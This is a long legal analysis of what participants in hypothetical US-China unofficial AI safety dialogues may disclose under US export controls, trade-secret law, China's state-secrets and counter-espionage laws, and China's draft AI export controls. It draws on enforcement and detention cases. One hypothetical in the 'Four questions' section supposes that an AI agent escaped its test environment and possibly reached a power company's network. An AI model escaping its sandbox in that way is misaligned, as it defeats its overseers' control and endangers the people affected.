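Discussing testing methods requires more care when the test concerns a dangerous subject. The Commerce Control List includes technology for producing certain pathogens and for developing some hacking tools. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might include correct instructions as its answer key. Telling a Chinese professor how often the model succeeded would normally be fine, but sharing the answer key might violate export controls.

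Both countries have an interest in sharing security advice, since neither wants criminals to steal a powerful model. Most of that advice, such as limiting access, keeping logs and requiring two people to approve a transfer, is general and is either not "technology" under the export rules or not on the control list. An unpublished design for custom encryption is more likely to need a licence for China. Passwords and keys are also sensitive, because BIS treats knowingly giving someone access to controlled technology like giving them the technology itself.

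The chip detail most clearly calls for a licence, and the lab researcher might share it without realising that. Participants often discuss how to verify a future AI agreement, and one idea is to build monitoring features into chips. Proposing that chips report their location is policy discussion, but an unpublished explanation of how to build that feature into a particular advanced processor could be controlled technology.

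### The short life of the model-weight control

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model, so they are the most valuable thing an AI company could lose. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration placed the first specific export control on model weights, as part of a larger regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule.

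The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A leading AI chip of the time could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, one such chip would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand would need about four months.

Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any foreign country. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS intended to approve most applications for exports to a group of close allies and refuse most others. The control did not apply to models with public weights, or to closed models trained with less computing power than the most advanced public model. The threshold would therefore have risen as public models improved.

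The control also had a narrow exemption for deemed exports, which covered permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the allied countries. Without a licence, an American AI company could have let a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff work with the weights, but could not have given them to a Chinese professor visiting Boston.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but they never had to. That month the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule but did not complete the formal process for eighteen months. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a May 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for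 Congress, noted that the rule was still legally in effect.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that the changes removed the control-list entry for model weights. In theory, someone who sent weights abroad without a licence between May 2025 and November 2026 broke a rule that was still in force, but a prosecutor would struggle to convince a jury that the defendant should have ignored a public promise not to enforce it.

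Weights that a company keeps secret are probably now EAR99 if no other entry covers them. Sending them to an organisation on the Entity List would still require a licence. A workshop participant is very unlikely to hand over a frontier model, and if one did, the company's lawyers would respond long before BIS.

Letting foreign colleagues use a model is different from giving them its weights. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November rule narrows this position but does not abandon it. The new restrictions concern data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, far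 more than a demonstration would use. The lab researcher could therefore probably let the engineer type questions into an unreleased model, but might need a licence to explain how the company tested it.

### Limits on what Americans may help with

Some export controls can restrict what a person does even if they share no information that would need a licence. BIS restricts "U.S. persons", wherever they are, from certain activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence. Since 2022 it has also restricted them from helping to develop or produce the most advanced chips at facilities in China.

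For this purpose, "US person" includes anyone physically in the United States. The postdoc therefore counts as a foreign person when someone shares technology with them in their Boston office, but as a US person if they advise a Chinese chip factory by video call from that office.

An ordinary discussion of AI safety carries little of this risk, but the risk is greater if a participant takes on follow-up work. If a Chinese partner asks the lab researcher to help make an AI system more reliable, and the system turns out to analyse intercepted communications for military intelligence, calling the work safety research would not make it legal. The restriction depends on what the researcher knew, and knowledge can include deliberately ignoring obvious warning signs.

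### Arms rules and the conviction of John Reece Roth

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and the technical data needed to design, build or operate them. Like the Commerce Department's rules, they apply to speech and visual inspection, but they are stricter in several ways. For example, they consider every citizenship a listener has ever held. A Canadian engineer born in Shanghai counts as Canadian under the Commerce Department's rules, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the State Department's. The State Department also has a general policy of refusing licences for China.

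They also restrict "defence services", which include helping foreigners to design or use a weapon. An American's help can count as a defence service even if it uses only public information. If the retired official helped a Chinese military laboratory to improve the software in an armed drone, citing only published papers would not excuse it.

Arguing that a human should approve every use of lethal force involves no technical data, and neither does a general description of what a weapon is for. Participants in dialogues on military AI can therefore discuss most questions of principle. The risk rises when they discuss how to implement a principle, such as how a particular American targeting system prompts its operator for confirmation.

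John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, is the best-known example of an academic who went to prison under these rules. He worked on a US Air Force project to use plasma devices to control the flight of drones. Prosecutors said that he had given a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted technical data, and had taken some of it on a lecture trip to China in 2006. The university's export control officer had warned him about the restrictions.

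A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove he knew the data was on the official list of military items. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the list.

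Roth's case is alarming for professors because he was not a spy, and giving work to graduate students is a normal part of academic life. However, he was working on a military contract that restricted foreign participation, and he had received a specific warning. The lab researcher would be in a similar position only after taking on restricted military work and then ignoring the company's export lawyers. The case is therefore weak evidence that someone could go to prison for a spontaneous answer about testing commercial AI models.

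### Penalties and the enforcement record

A person who wilfully violates either set of rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent to break the law. The maximum is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Civil penalties under the arms rules can exceed $1 million. BIS can also ban a person or company from exporting, which for an AI company could be worse than a fine.

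Recent cases have mostly involved large companies and physical goods or commercial software. Miller & Chevalier describe three:

- In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university that was using another name. The combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.
- In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chip-making equipment. This was twice the value of the transactions, the maximum the law allows.
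- In June 2026 the German company Bosch received a civil penalty of about $36 million because sensors and software made in Germany had gone to Huawei. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the company's decision to report itself.

The Cadence case is the most relevant to convenors. BIS said the company had "reason to know" its customer's true identity and should have looked into the warning signs. A convenor who accepts an unfamiliar research centre as co-host without checking who is behind it could face a similar accusation if participants then share unpublished technology with it.

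Deemed-export cases are less common and usually arise from employment rather than conversation. In 2014, Intevac, a California manufacturer, agreed to pay $115,000, partly because it had given a Russian employee access to controlled technology. No publicly known criminal or civil case concerns something a participant said at an unofficial AI dialogue.

That record could reflect restraint or the difficulty of finding out what people say in private. BIS will have more capacity to investigate. It received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement staff. Its recent priorities have been smuggled chips and front companies, so the new agents would be unlikely to start with conversations about testing methods.

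### Company trade secrets

Company secrecy could be a more practical worry for the lab researcher than export law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished testing methods, security designs and lists of failed experiments can all qualify, even if they need no export licence. The company could fire or sue a researcher who disclosed a trade secret without permission, and it would not need to prove a crime. Its approval of a set of slides does not cover the researcher's answers to questions afterwards. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, or fifteen if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft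 of trade secrets for copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A researcher who says too much while trying to help a colleague fix a safety test has done nothing comparable, and prosecutors would have to prove an intent to benefit someone other than the owner.

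## Chinese secrecy rules: what Chinese participants may disclose

Chinese participants in unofficial talks can go to prison for giving foreigners unclassified information. The State Secrets Law protects information that officials have formally classified, but Article 111 of the Criminal Law also punishes people who give foreigners "intelligence", which Chinese courts define loosely. Export controls limit what engineers can share about technology, and in October 2026 the government proposed extending them to 23 AI technologies.

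At the hypothetical Beijing workshop, China's secrecy rules mainly affect the professor, who sees draft AI rules before the public does, and the engineer, whose company builds large models. The postdoc is a Chinese citizen, so they must follow Chinese secrecy law even in Boston.

### How officials classify information

A state secret must concern national security and interests, and officials must have classified it through a legal procedure that limits who may know it for a set period. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (NPC Standing Committee, 2024) lists subjects that include major policy decisions, diplomacy, economic and social development, and science and technology, and the national secrecy authority can add others. Communist Party secrets count if they meet the same test. The Standing Committee of China's parliament revised the law in February 2024.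 *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, by the lawyer Ross (2024), notes that the revision kept the original broad definition.

The person handling a matter proposes a grade, and the head of the organisation or someone the head chooses approves it. Central and provincial bodies can use all three grades, and city governments can use the lower two. They can also authorise other organisations to classify, so a state university may be able to make its own research secret. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) sets out these rules in Chinese beside the earlier versions.

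The grade matters most when someone passes the information abroad. The last column below gives the usual sentence under Article 111 for a single item. "Intelligence" has no grade because information can count as intelligence without being classified.

| Grade | Expected harm from a leak | Normal limit on secrecy | Usual sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Ten years to life |
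| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Five to ten years |
| Confidential | Some | 10 years | Up to five years |
| "Intelligence" | Not graded | None | Up to five years, or more if the harm is serious |

Officials must mark secret documents and may not mark anything else. Since September 2024, bodies with classification powers have also had to list their secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). This should make the system more predictable for people who work inside it. But the authorities publish the detailed rules on what counts as secret only "within the relevant scope", so a professor who advises a ministry a few times a year may never see them.

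An unmarked document can also be awaiting a decision on its secrecy grade. If an organisation thinks a document needs a grade that only a higher body can give, it must protect the document immediately and then ask for a decision.

The American system has three grades with the same English names as China's, and it also covers some scientific and economic information. The executive order on classification that Barack Obama signed in 2009 bars officials from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need. Chinese law has no such presumption in favour of openness, and it imposes a duty of secrecy on every citizen. US law is just as strict about nuclear weapons. Information on their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

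### Work secrets

The 2024 revision also added work secrets to the law. A work secret is information that an official body produces or obtains in its work, and that is not a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The law requires official bodies to protect such information and leaves the details to separate rules. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the term has no clear definition.

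An earlier draft required harm to an organisation's normal work, national security or the public interest, while the final text requires only an adverse effect of some kind. A ministry's unpublished timetable for AI testing rules could easily qualify, because companies might lobby against the rules if they knew the rules were coming.

Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision was not meant to increase the risks for people doing business in China. The wording partly supports this view, since it requires official bodies to protect their own information and creates no new crime. Disclosing a work secret inside China would normally lead to workplace discipline. But an unpublished work secret may count as "intelligence" if the professor shares it with a foreigner.

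American agencies also restrict sensitive unclassified information, which they call "controlled unclassified information." They publish a register of the categories, so an American official can at least look up whether a kind of document is covered.

According to China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024), the official reason for the revision was that digital technology had made secrets harder to manage. This concern is reasonable, since a phone can copy large numbers of documents in minutes. It helps explain the new rules on networks and data, but much less why the definition of a work secret is so vague.

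### Travel and jobs after secret work

People whose posts give them access to state secrets need permission to leave the country. Officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to the national interest. After leaving their posts, these people enter a cooling-off period that limits where they can work and whether they can travel. The period has usually lasted six months to three years, depending on how much the person knew. They must keep the secrets even after it ends.

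These restrictions depend on the person's post, so reading an occasional draft may not be enough to bring the professor under them. If the university has designated the professor's job as one with access to secrets, the professor would need permission to attend a workshop moved to Singapore. If permission is refused, the convenor might only receive an email about a scheduling conflict. Reported travel limits on AI researchers at private companies are separate from these restrictions.

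By contrast, a retired American official who has given up a clearance can normally fly to Beijing without asking anyone.

### Article 111 and the meaning of "intelligence"

Article 111 makes it a crime to steal, spy out, buy or illegally provide state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or person from abroad. A person can commit this crime without receiving money or working for a spy agency. A conversation in Beijing can be an offence, because Chinese security rules treat foreigners inside the country as people from abroad.

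In January 2001 the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation that judges still use. It defines intelligence as matters concerning national security and interests that the authorities have not made public, or that should not be public under the relevant rules. "Interests" could cover China's economy, its technology and its bargaining position with Washington, so much unpublished information about AI could fit the definition.

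The penalties in the table come from the same interpretation. Giving someone abroad three or more items classified as "secret" raises the sentence to at least ten years. The Criminal Law also allows the death penalty when the harm to the state is especially grave.

Chinese courts must get an opinion from a secrecy agency when deciding whether something is intelligence, according to CBL Translations' *China Anti-Espionage Law Compliance Explained*, a guide for foreign businesses. It describes the case of Zhu, the president of a seed company who sold five proprietary strains of rice to a foreign spy agency through a supposed business partnership. The secrecy office decided that the seeds were intelligence, and a court in Hefei sentenced Zhu to 18 months. Intelligence is therefore not limited to military information, and a company's AI methods could qualify by the same reasoning. However, Zhu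 sold the seeds to a foreign intelligence service, which is much more serious than talking at a workshop.

Older cases are more worrying for academics and for people who attend private briefings:

- In 2001 a court in Shenzhen sentenced Xu Zerong, a political scientist with an Oxford doctorate, to 13 years. The main charge was that he had sent a South Korean scholar copies of books from the 1950s about the Korean War.
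- In 2005 a court in Changsha sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years for emailing a website in New York his notes on an internal briefing. The briefing concerned how the press should handle the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the secrecy authorities certified the contents as top secret.

The professor could accidentally do something similar to what Shi did by repeating what an official said in a closed meeting. But Shi was exposing censorship, which the government treats as a political threat, and an AI dialogue that both governments tolerate does not pose the same threat. No publicly known case under Article 111 concerns unofficial AI talks. That is less reassuring than it would be in the United States, because Chinese courts try secrets cases behind closed doors and do not publish many of the judgments.

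The US Espionage Act also covers more than classified documents, and passing national defence information to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or death. The Act is narrower than Article 111, however, because the information must concern defence and the government must have tried to keep it secret. An American defendant can ask a jury to reject the government's view of what is sensitive, while a Chinese defendant has little chance of overturning the secrecy agency's opinion.

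### Whether a speaker can know in advance

The professor could avoid the most obvious offences by never repeating anything from a marked document, but Article 111 also applies to unmarked information if the speaker knew or should have known that it concerned national security and interests. Prosecutors could easily argue that an adviser to a ministry should have known.

Participants may struggle to find out whether information is secret before they disclose it. When officials disagree about whether something is secret, the national or a provincial secrecy department decides. The law gives this procedure to organisations, so the professor would have to persuade the university to use it. That might work for a slide prepared a month ahead, but not for a follow-up question from the retired official over dinner.

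The 2024 law requires organisations to protect data that would become a state secret when combined, even if the separate pieces are harmless. American officials can classify compilations too, but Chinese researchers who build one from open sources may have no way to check whether the result is secret.

The authorities can also decide after a conversation that its content was secret. In a leak investigation, the secrecy department can assess whether the information was a state secret and at what grade. In theory, this only applies existing rules to a document that somebody forgot to mark. That is defensible, since otherwise an official could leak an unmarked war plan and escape punishment. But to someone who cannot read the rules, it looks the same as classifying the information afterwards.

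Xue Feng, an American geologist, spent more than seven years in custody after helping his employer, a US consultancy, buy a database on Chinese oil wells. A Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in 2010. His defenders said that the authorities had classified the data only after the purchase. The case shows that foreigners who receive information can also face charges under laws other than the Counter-Espionage Law.

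US officials can also classify information late, for example after a member of the public has requested it, although the 2009 order restricts when they may do so. Prosecutors would find it difficult to convict an American for an earlier disclosure on the basis of late classification alone.

### Export controls on AI technology

Chinese export law can apply to the engineer's technical explanations even if they contain no secrets. The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It covers technology that leaves China through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Breaking the rules can lead to fines or prosecution for smuggling, illegal business or leaking state secrets.

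A separate Export Control Law covers military and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Under it, a Chinese citizen who gives controlled technical data to a foreigner is exporting it, even if both are in Beijing. This resembles the US rule on deemed exports.

On 16 October 2026 the ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, including 23 in AI. The announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) excludes AI technology that is already public through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means. The public had until 15 November to comment. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

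The draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- Training it took at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold that the Biden administration chose for its short-lived control on model weights.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which are mostly weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

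The draft would also require a licence for models trained on what the government calls "important data", and would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category. It sets more detailed tests for AI agents, such as whether a system can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks or coordinate at least 60 agents at once. The proposed bans also cover high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

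The exemption for public technology would help open-source developers most. Rong counts three Chinese models above the two-trillion threshold: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The first two have open versions that the controls would not affect, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed. An engineer could explain the published design of Kimi K3 to anyone at the workshop, but might need a licence to explain unpublished details of how ERNIE 5.0 works. The exemption does not automatically cover unpublished details of an open model, such as how its developers filtered the training data.

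Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that technology a company plans to open-source later would get an automatic licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the same treatment would apply to joint research using overseas resources and to work on international standards. If the engineer and the lab researcher started a joint project to write a common test for AI agents, the engineer's company could probably get approval quickly. It would still have to apply, whereas the similar US exclusion for work on published standards requires no application.

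Some safety research may have no such route. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI systems that write and modify malicious code, and would restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws. These abilities are obvious subjects for a joint safety test because both governments worry about them. The engineer could discuss the danger in general terms, but might be unable to get a licence to explain how the company's model produces malicious code.

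### The interim registration duty

Exporters already have to register before they transfer any technology on the draft list, and the duty will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers transfers that were under way on 16 October. A company has to register when it sells listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other situations. The company must judge for itself whether the duty applies. When it registers, it has to identify the recipient and give the technology's purpose, destination and expected price.

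A spoken answer at a workshop does not fit this form well, because nobody is selling or licensing anything. If the engineer's company later gave an American laboratory unpublished code under a research agreement, that could count as licensing. The spokesperson said that whether a company is exporting a model depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Letting customers abroad use a restricted model through a website or an app does not count as an export, but installing it on servers abroad does. By this reasoning, letting the Americans type questions into the model would be safer than explaining how it works.

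The draft seems to concern business deals more than conversations. Rong links it to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese officials had also talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

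The spokesperson said the controls were meant to keep AI under human control and to stop criminals or other non-state groups from attacking important systems. The spokesperson added that the draft was not aimed at any country and that China wanted dialogue with other countries about AI escaping control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted analysts who said that updating the list was normal now that China exports advanced technology as well as importing it. American officials cannot easily dismiss these arguments because they use similar ones to defend US controls.

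Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a state-media commentary, reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. As state media, Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in calming investors, but its examples suggest that the interim system is not a general ban.

### Four questions at the workshop

Suppose the lab researcher asks the professor and the engineer about a safety incident, a test result, the government's plans and China's computing capacity.

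**A safety incident.** The researcher has heard that one of the engineer's AI agents escaped a test environment. The engineer can discuss whatever the company has published about it. An unpublished incident that stayed inside the company is probably only a business secret, but giving business secrets to foreigners without permission is a separate crime in China. The risk rises sharply if the agent got into a power company's network, because that concerns national security. A 2021 regulation also bars people from telling foreigners about undisclosed software flaws, unless the foreigner supplies the affected product. The engineer may be able to say that an agent escaped, but not which flaw it used. If a ministry investigated, the professor should assume its findings are at least a work secret.

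The engineer and the professor can both safely share a test result, such as a model's failure rate, if it has already been published. An unpublished failure rate for a commercial chatbot is unlikely to interest a secrecy agency, so the engineer mainly needs the company's permission. The failure rate of a model that the military uses could be a state secret. Explaining the test method also raises the export question, particularly if the test involves hacking. If the professor got the result from a ministry, the ministry's rules on work secrets would still apply, even though the data came from the company.

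Government plans are the professor's most dangerous subject. Once the ministry has published a draft rule, anyone can discuss it. Before that, telling the Americans when testing will become compulsory could reveal a work secret. Telling them what Beijing plans to offer at the next official AI talks could reveal a state secret about diplomacy. Calling such a statement a personal prediction would not help much if it matched an unpublished document that the professor had read. The engineer faces less risk when guessing from public speeches, but not when repeating what officials told the company at a private consultation.

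**Computing capacity.** The number of advanced chips in the engineer's data centre is business information, but in China it may also show how well American export controls are working, or whether the company has found a way around them. A prosecutor could easily connect that to the national interest. An American company would usually treat its own figure as a trade secret, and the US government would not classify it unless the computers did secret work. The professor could repeat one Chinese company's published total, but adding up unpublished figures from ten companies to estimate the country's capacity would be much riskier, even if each company had shared its figure willingly.

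## China's counter-espionage law: what foreign visitors and organisers risk

Foreign participants in an unofficial dialogue are subject to China's Counter-Espionage Law as soon as they enter the country. A visitor can commit espionage under this law by obtaining an unpublished document that officials connect with national security, even if the visitor does not work for an intelligence service. State security officers can search the visitor's laptop and stop the visitor from leaving China.

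Very few visitors meet these officers. But in June 2026 China detained an American scholar who had reportedly been invited by a Chinese university. Six months later, his wife still did not know what charges he faced.

### What counts as espionage

The law dates from 2014, and the Standing Committee of China's parliament revised it in April 2023. Article 4 of the official English text, China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), defines espionage. It includes hacking, helping an enemy to choose targets and unspecified "other espionage activities", but three other parts of the definition matter more to people who attend meetings:

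- endangering China's national security on behalf of a spy organisation or its agent, or in collusion with them
- joining a spy organisation, or accepting a task from it or its agent
- stealing, spying out, illegally buying or illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence, or any other "document, data, material or article" that concerns China's security or interests

The rule about documents applies even to foreigners who have no link to a spy organisation. Suppose the retired official at the hypothetical Beijing workshop asks to see the draft rule on AI testing, and the professor emails a copy. The professor has probably broken China's secrecy rules, and an investigator could accuse the retired official of "spying out" the document. Article 4 does not specify how much a visitor must know about a document's sensitivity.

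The law does not define a spy organisation either, and at least one Chinese court seems to have read the term very broadly. Dong Yuyu, a senior editor at the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily, had met foreign diplomats for decades as part of his job. Officers arrested him in February 2022 during lunch with a Japanese diplomat, according to The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023). A Beijing court sentenced him to seven years in prison in November 2024. His family said the court called the Japanese embassy a spy organisation in its judgment. If a court took the same view of the US embassy, a retired official who promised a friend at the embassy an account of the workshop would have accepted a task from a spy organisation.

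Questions about other countries may be no safer, because the law also covers a spy organisation's work in China against a third country if that work endangers China's security.

Article 10 requires the authorities to investigate espionage by foreign organisations and individuals, and does not limit this to what they do inside China. The Criminal Law is narrower, generally applying to foreigners' conduct abroad only if the offence carries at least three years in prison and is also a crime where it happened. However, it treats a crime as committed in China if the consequences occur there, and a prosecutor could easily argue that harm to China's security occurs in China. If a lab researcher emailed the engineer from San Francisco for unpublished data, the Chinese authorities could not detain the researcher there, but could do so on the researcher's next trip to Beijing.

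### Searches, questioning and exit bans

The Ministry of State Security and its local branches enforce the law. With approval from the head of a city-level branch, officers can examine the electronic devices of "relevant individuals or organizations" and demand documents. The text does not require them to suspect the owner of spying, although they need a suspected link to espionage before they search a person or a room. More detailed inspection rules took effect in July 2024. The ministry said at the time that ordinary travellers would not have their phones checked at the border.

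A search can harm people other than the person searched. The convenor's phone holds three months of messages from the professor about the workshop, and some may include remarks about the ministry that the professor would not want state security to read.

Officers can summon someone for questioning for up to eight hours, or up to 24 in complex cases that may lead to detention or criminal charges. They must promptly tell the person's family the reason, unless this could hinder the investigation. Article 32 requires people to provide information truthfully and forbids them to refuse, so Americans do not have the right to silence they are used to. Someone who knows about another person's espionage crime and withholds evidence can be detained for up to ten days, even if the refusal is not itself a crime. Officers could therefore press the convenor to give evidence against the professor.

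Article 33 allows exit bans on two grounds. First, the Ministry of State Security can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if it thinks the person might harm national security or cause significant losses to the national interest once abroad. A Chinese postdoc working in Boston could face such a ban after going home for a family holiday, and lose the job. Second, people of any nationality can be banned from leaving if they are suspected of spying, and a provincial branch of the ministry can order the ban. Neither ground requires a criminal charge or a judge's approval. The authorities must lift a ban when the reason for it no longer applies, but the law does not set a maximum length.

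Other laws also allow exit bans. Under China's exit and entry law, for example, a court can stop a foreigner from leaving because of an unresolved civil case, which could include a dispute over a conference bill. The China Project reported that Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group in Madrid, had counted at least 15 laws that allow exit bans and estimated that tens of thousands of people in China are under one at any time. Most are presumably Chinese citizens.

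Chinese authorities may still treat serving officials as government employees when they attend Track 1.5 meetings in a private capacity. In 2025, China stopped an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving after a family visit, reportedly because his visa application had not mentioned his government job.

The ministry can also refuse entry to foreigners who might endanger national security. A refusal could end the career of someone whose work depends on regular meetings in Beijing, even if they are never arrested.

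### Fines, expulsion and prison

Many acts of espionage under this law are not crimes, but an individual can still get a warning, up to 15 days in detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for them, or a larger fine if the person profited. An organisation can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. People can challenge these penalties before a higher authority and then in court, according to the China Daily text.

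The ministry can also order foreigners who break the law to leave China. Anyone it deports may not return for ten years, and the ministry's decision is final.

Prison sentences come from the Criminal Law, which the 2023 revision did not change. Joining a spy organisation or accepting a task from one carries a sentence of ten years to life, or three to ten years if the circumstances are minor. The most serious cases can carry the death penalty. Giving foreigners state secrets or "intelligence" is a separate crime under Article 111.

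On paper, this limits the effect of the broad wording about documents. A visitor who obtains something that is neither a state secret nor intelligence should face at most fifteen days in detention, and probably removal from China. But the courts define intelligence loosely enough to include much of the same material, so a visitor could not safely assume that obtaining a draft rule would bring only the lighter penalty.

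### From detention to trial

A serious case usually moves from the Counter-Espionage Law to the Criminal Procedure Law. In national security cases, investigators can begin with "residential surveillance at a designated location". They keep the suspect in a guarded room away from home, at a place they choose, often without telling the family where it is.

| Stage | Normal time limit | Access to a lawyer in a national security case |
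|---|---|---|
| Residential surveillance | Six months | Only with the investigators' permission |
| Criminal detention | Up to 37 days | Only with the investigators' permission |
| Investigation after formal arrest | Up to seven months | Only with the investigators' permission |
| Review by prosecutors | Up to six and a half months, including further investigation | Permission no longer required |
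| Trial | Three months, or longer with a higher court's approval | Permission not required |

Not every case goes through every stage, and investigators can restart some of the time limits if they say they have found another crime. Even without a restart, a suspect can spend more than a year in custody before a lawyer has a right to visit. Chinese courts hardly ever acquit anyone who reaches trial.

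Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist, has gone through much of this process. State security officers arrested him at Beijing's airport on 5 November 2024. His family hired a Chinese lawyer, who could not see him for more than 13 months, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). His wife said officials had interrogated him more than 100 times. By July 2026 he had not had a trial.

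A 1980 agreement with the United States requires China to report an American's detention within four days and to allow consular visits. Tang (2026) reported in *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* that US diplomats have seen Chen several times but may not discuss the case with him. The professor and the engineer would have no embassy to call. A Chinese-born American who entered on a Chinese passport might not have one either, because China does not recognise dual nationality.

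### How much changed in 2023

The revision alarmed many foreign observers. Zhang (2023), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that it extended the law beyond state secrets and intelligence to other material related to national security, and gave the authorities new surveillance powers. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that the US government, analysts and lawyers called the changes vague and warned that they would give officials more leeway. On this reading, ordinary research about China had become much more dangerous.

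Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, was less surprised by the text. He told The China Project that the older terms were already very broad. Courts already read "intelligence" so loosely that adding "documents, data, materials and articles" gave officers little new power. *The anti-espionage law is old wine in new bottles* (Table.Media, 2023) reports a similar view from the lawyer Kai Kim, who thought the law had changed practice only gradually.

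Daum said that state security already had enormous discretion, and that the revision had "doubled down on that, rather than fixing the problem". He accepted that some people might consider this discretion necessary against real threats, but thought the uncertainty it created was contrary to the rule of law.

The record supports Daum, since most of the best-known detentions of foreign scholars and think-tank staff happened before the 2023 revision, and the 2014 version already allowed officers to inspect electronic devices. The revision added explicit exit bans and clearer penalties for espionage that does not amount to a crime. Authorities can therefore now more easily impose a short detention or an expulsion, but the risk of a long prison sentence has probably changed little.

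Some critics doubt that the law's wording matters much. *The New Amendments to the PRC's Counter-Espionage Law*, a blog post, welcomed a change that extended protection from "citizens" to "individuals", including foreigners, but warned that the secret police can ignore the law when they want to. The two current American cases suggest that officers do follow some of the time limits, so the warning is too sweeping as a guide to everyday practice. It is still a fair reason not to rely on an argument about Article 4 after an arrest.

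China also has real spies to worry about. The CIA has published recruitment videos in Mandarin aimed at Chinese officials, and American prosecutors say that intelligence services use think tanks as cover, as in their case against Di Jin. A former US official who befriends a ministry adviser in Beijing would interest any competent security service. But the law is so vague that an honest visitor has no reliable way to avoid breaking it.

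### Min Zin's trip to Kunming

Min Zin is a US citizen who was born in Myanmar and took part in its 1988 democracy movement. He runs ISP-Myanmar, a think tank that studies the country's conflict and its relations with China, and is a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. ISP-Myanmar held regular exchanges with Chinese counterparts, and an acquaintance said Min Zin had visited China several times before, according to ABC News' *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China* (2026).

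On 3 June 2026 he flew to Kunming, in south-western China. Diplomats and other sources told NPR that officers detained him on arrival at the airport and that a Chinese academic institution had invited him. NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026) did not name the institution. The Burmese broadcaster DVB reported in December that a local university had invited him to an academic workshop.

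China's foreign ministry confirmed the detention nine days later and said officials suspected him of espionage and endangering national security. It has not said publicly what he allegedly did. In August the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, declared him wrongfully detained, which allows Washington to put more resources into getting him released. DVB reported that he had gone six months without contact with a lawyer or his family.

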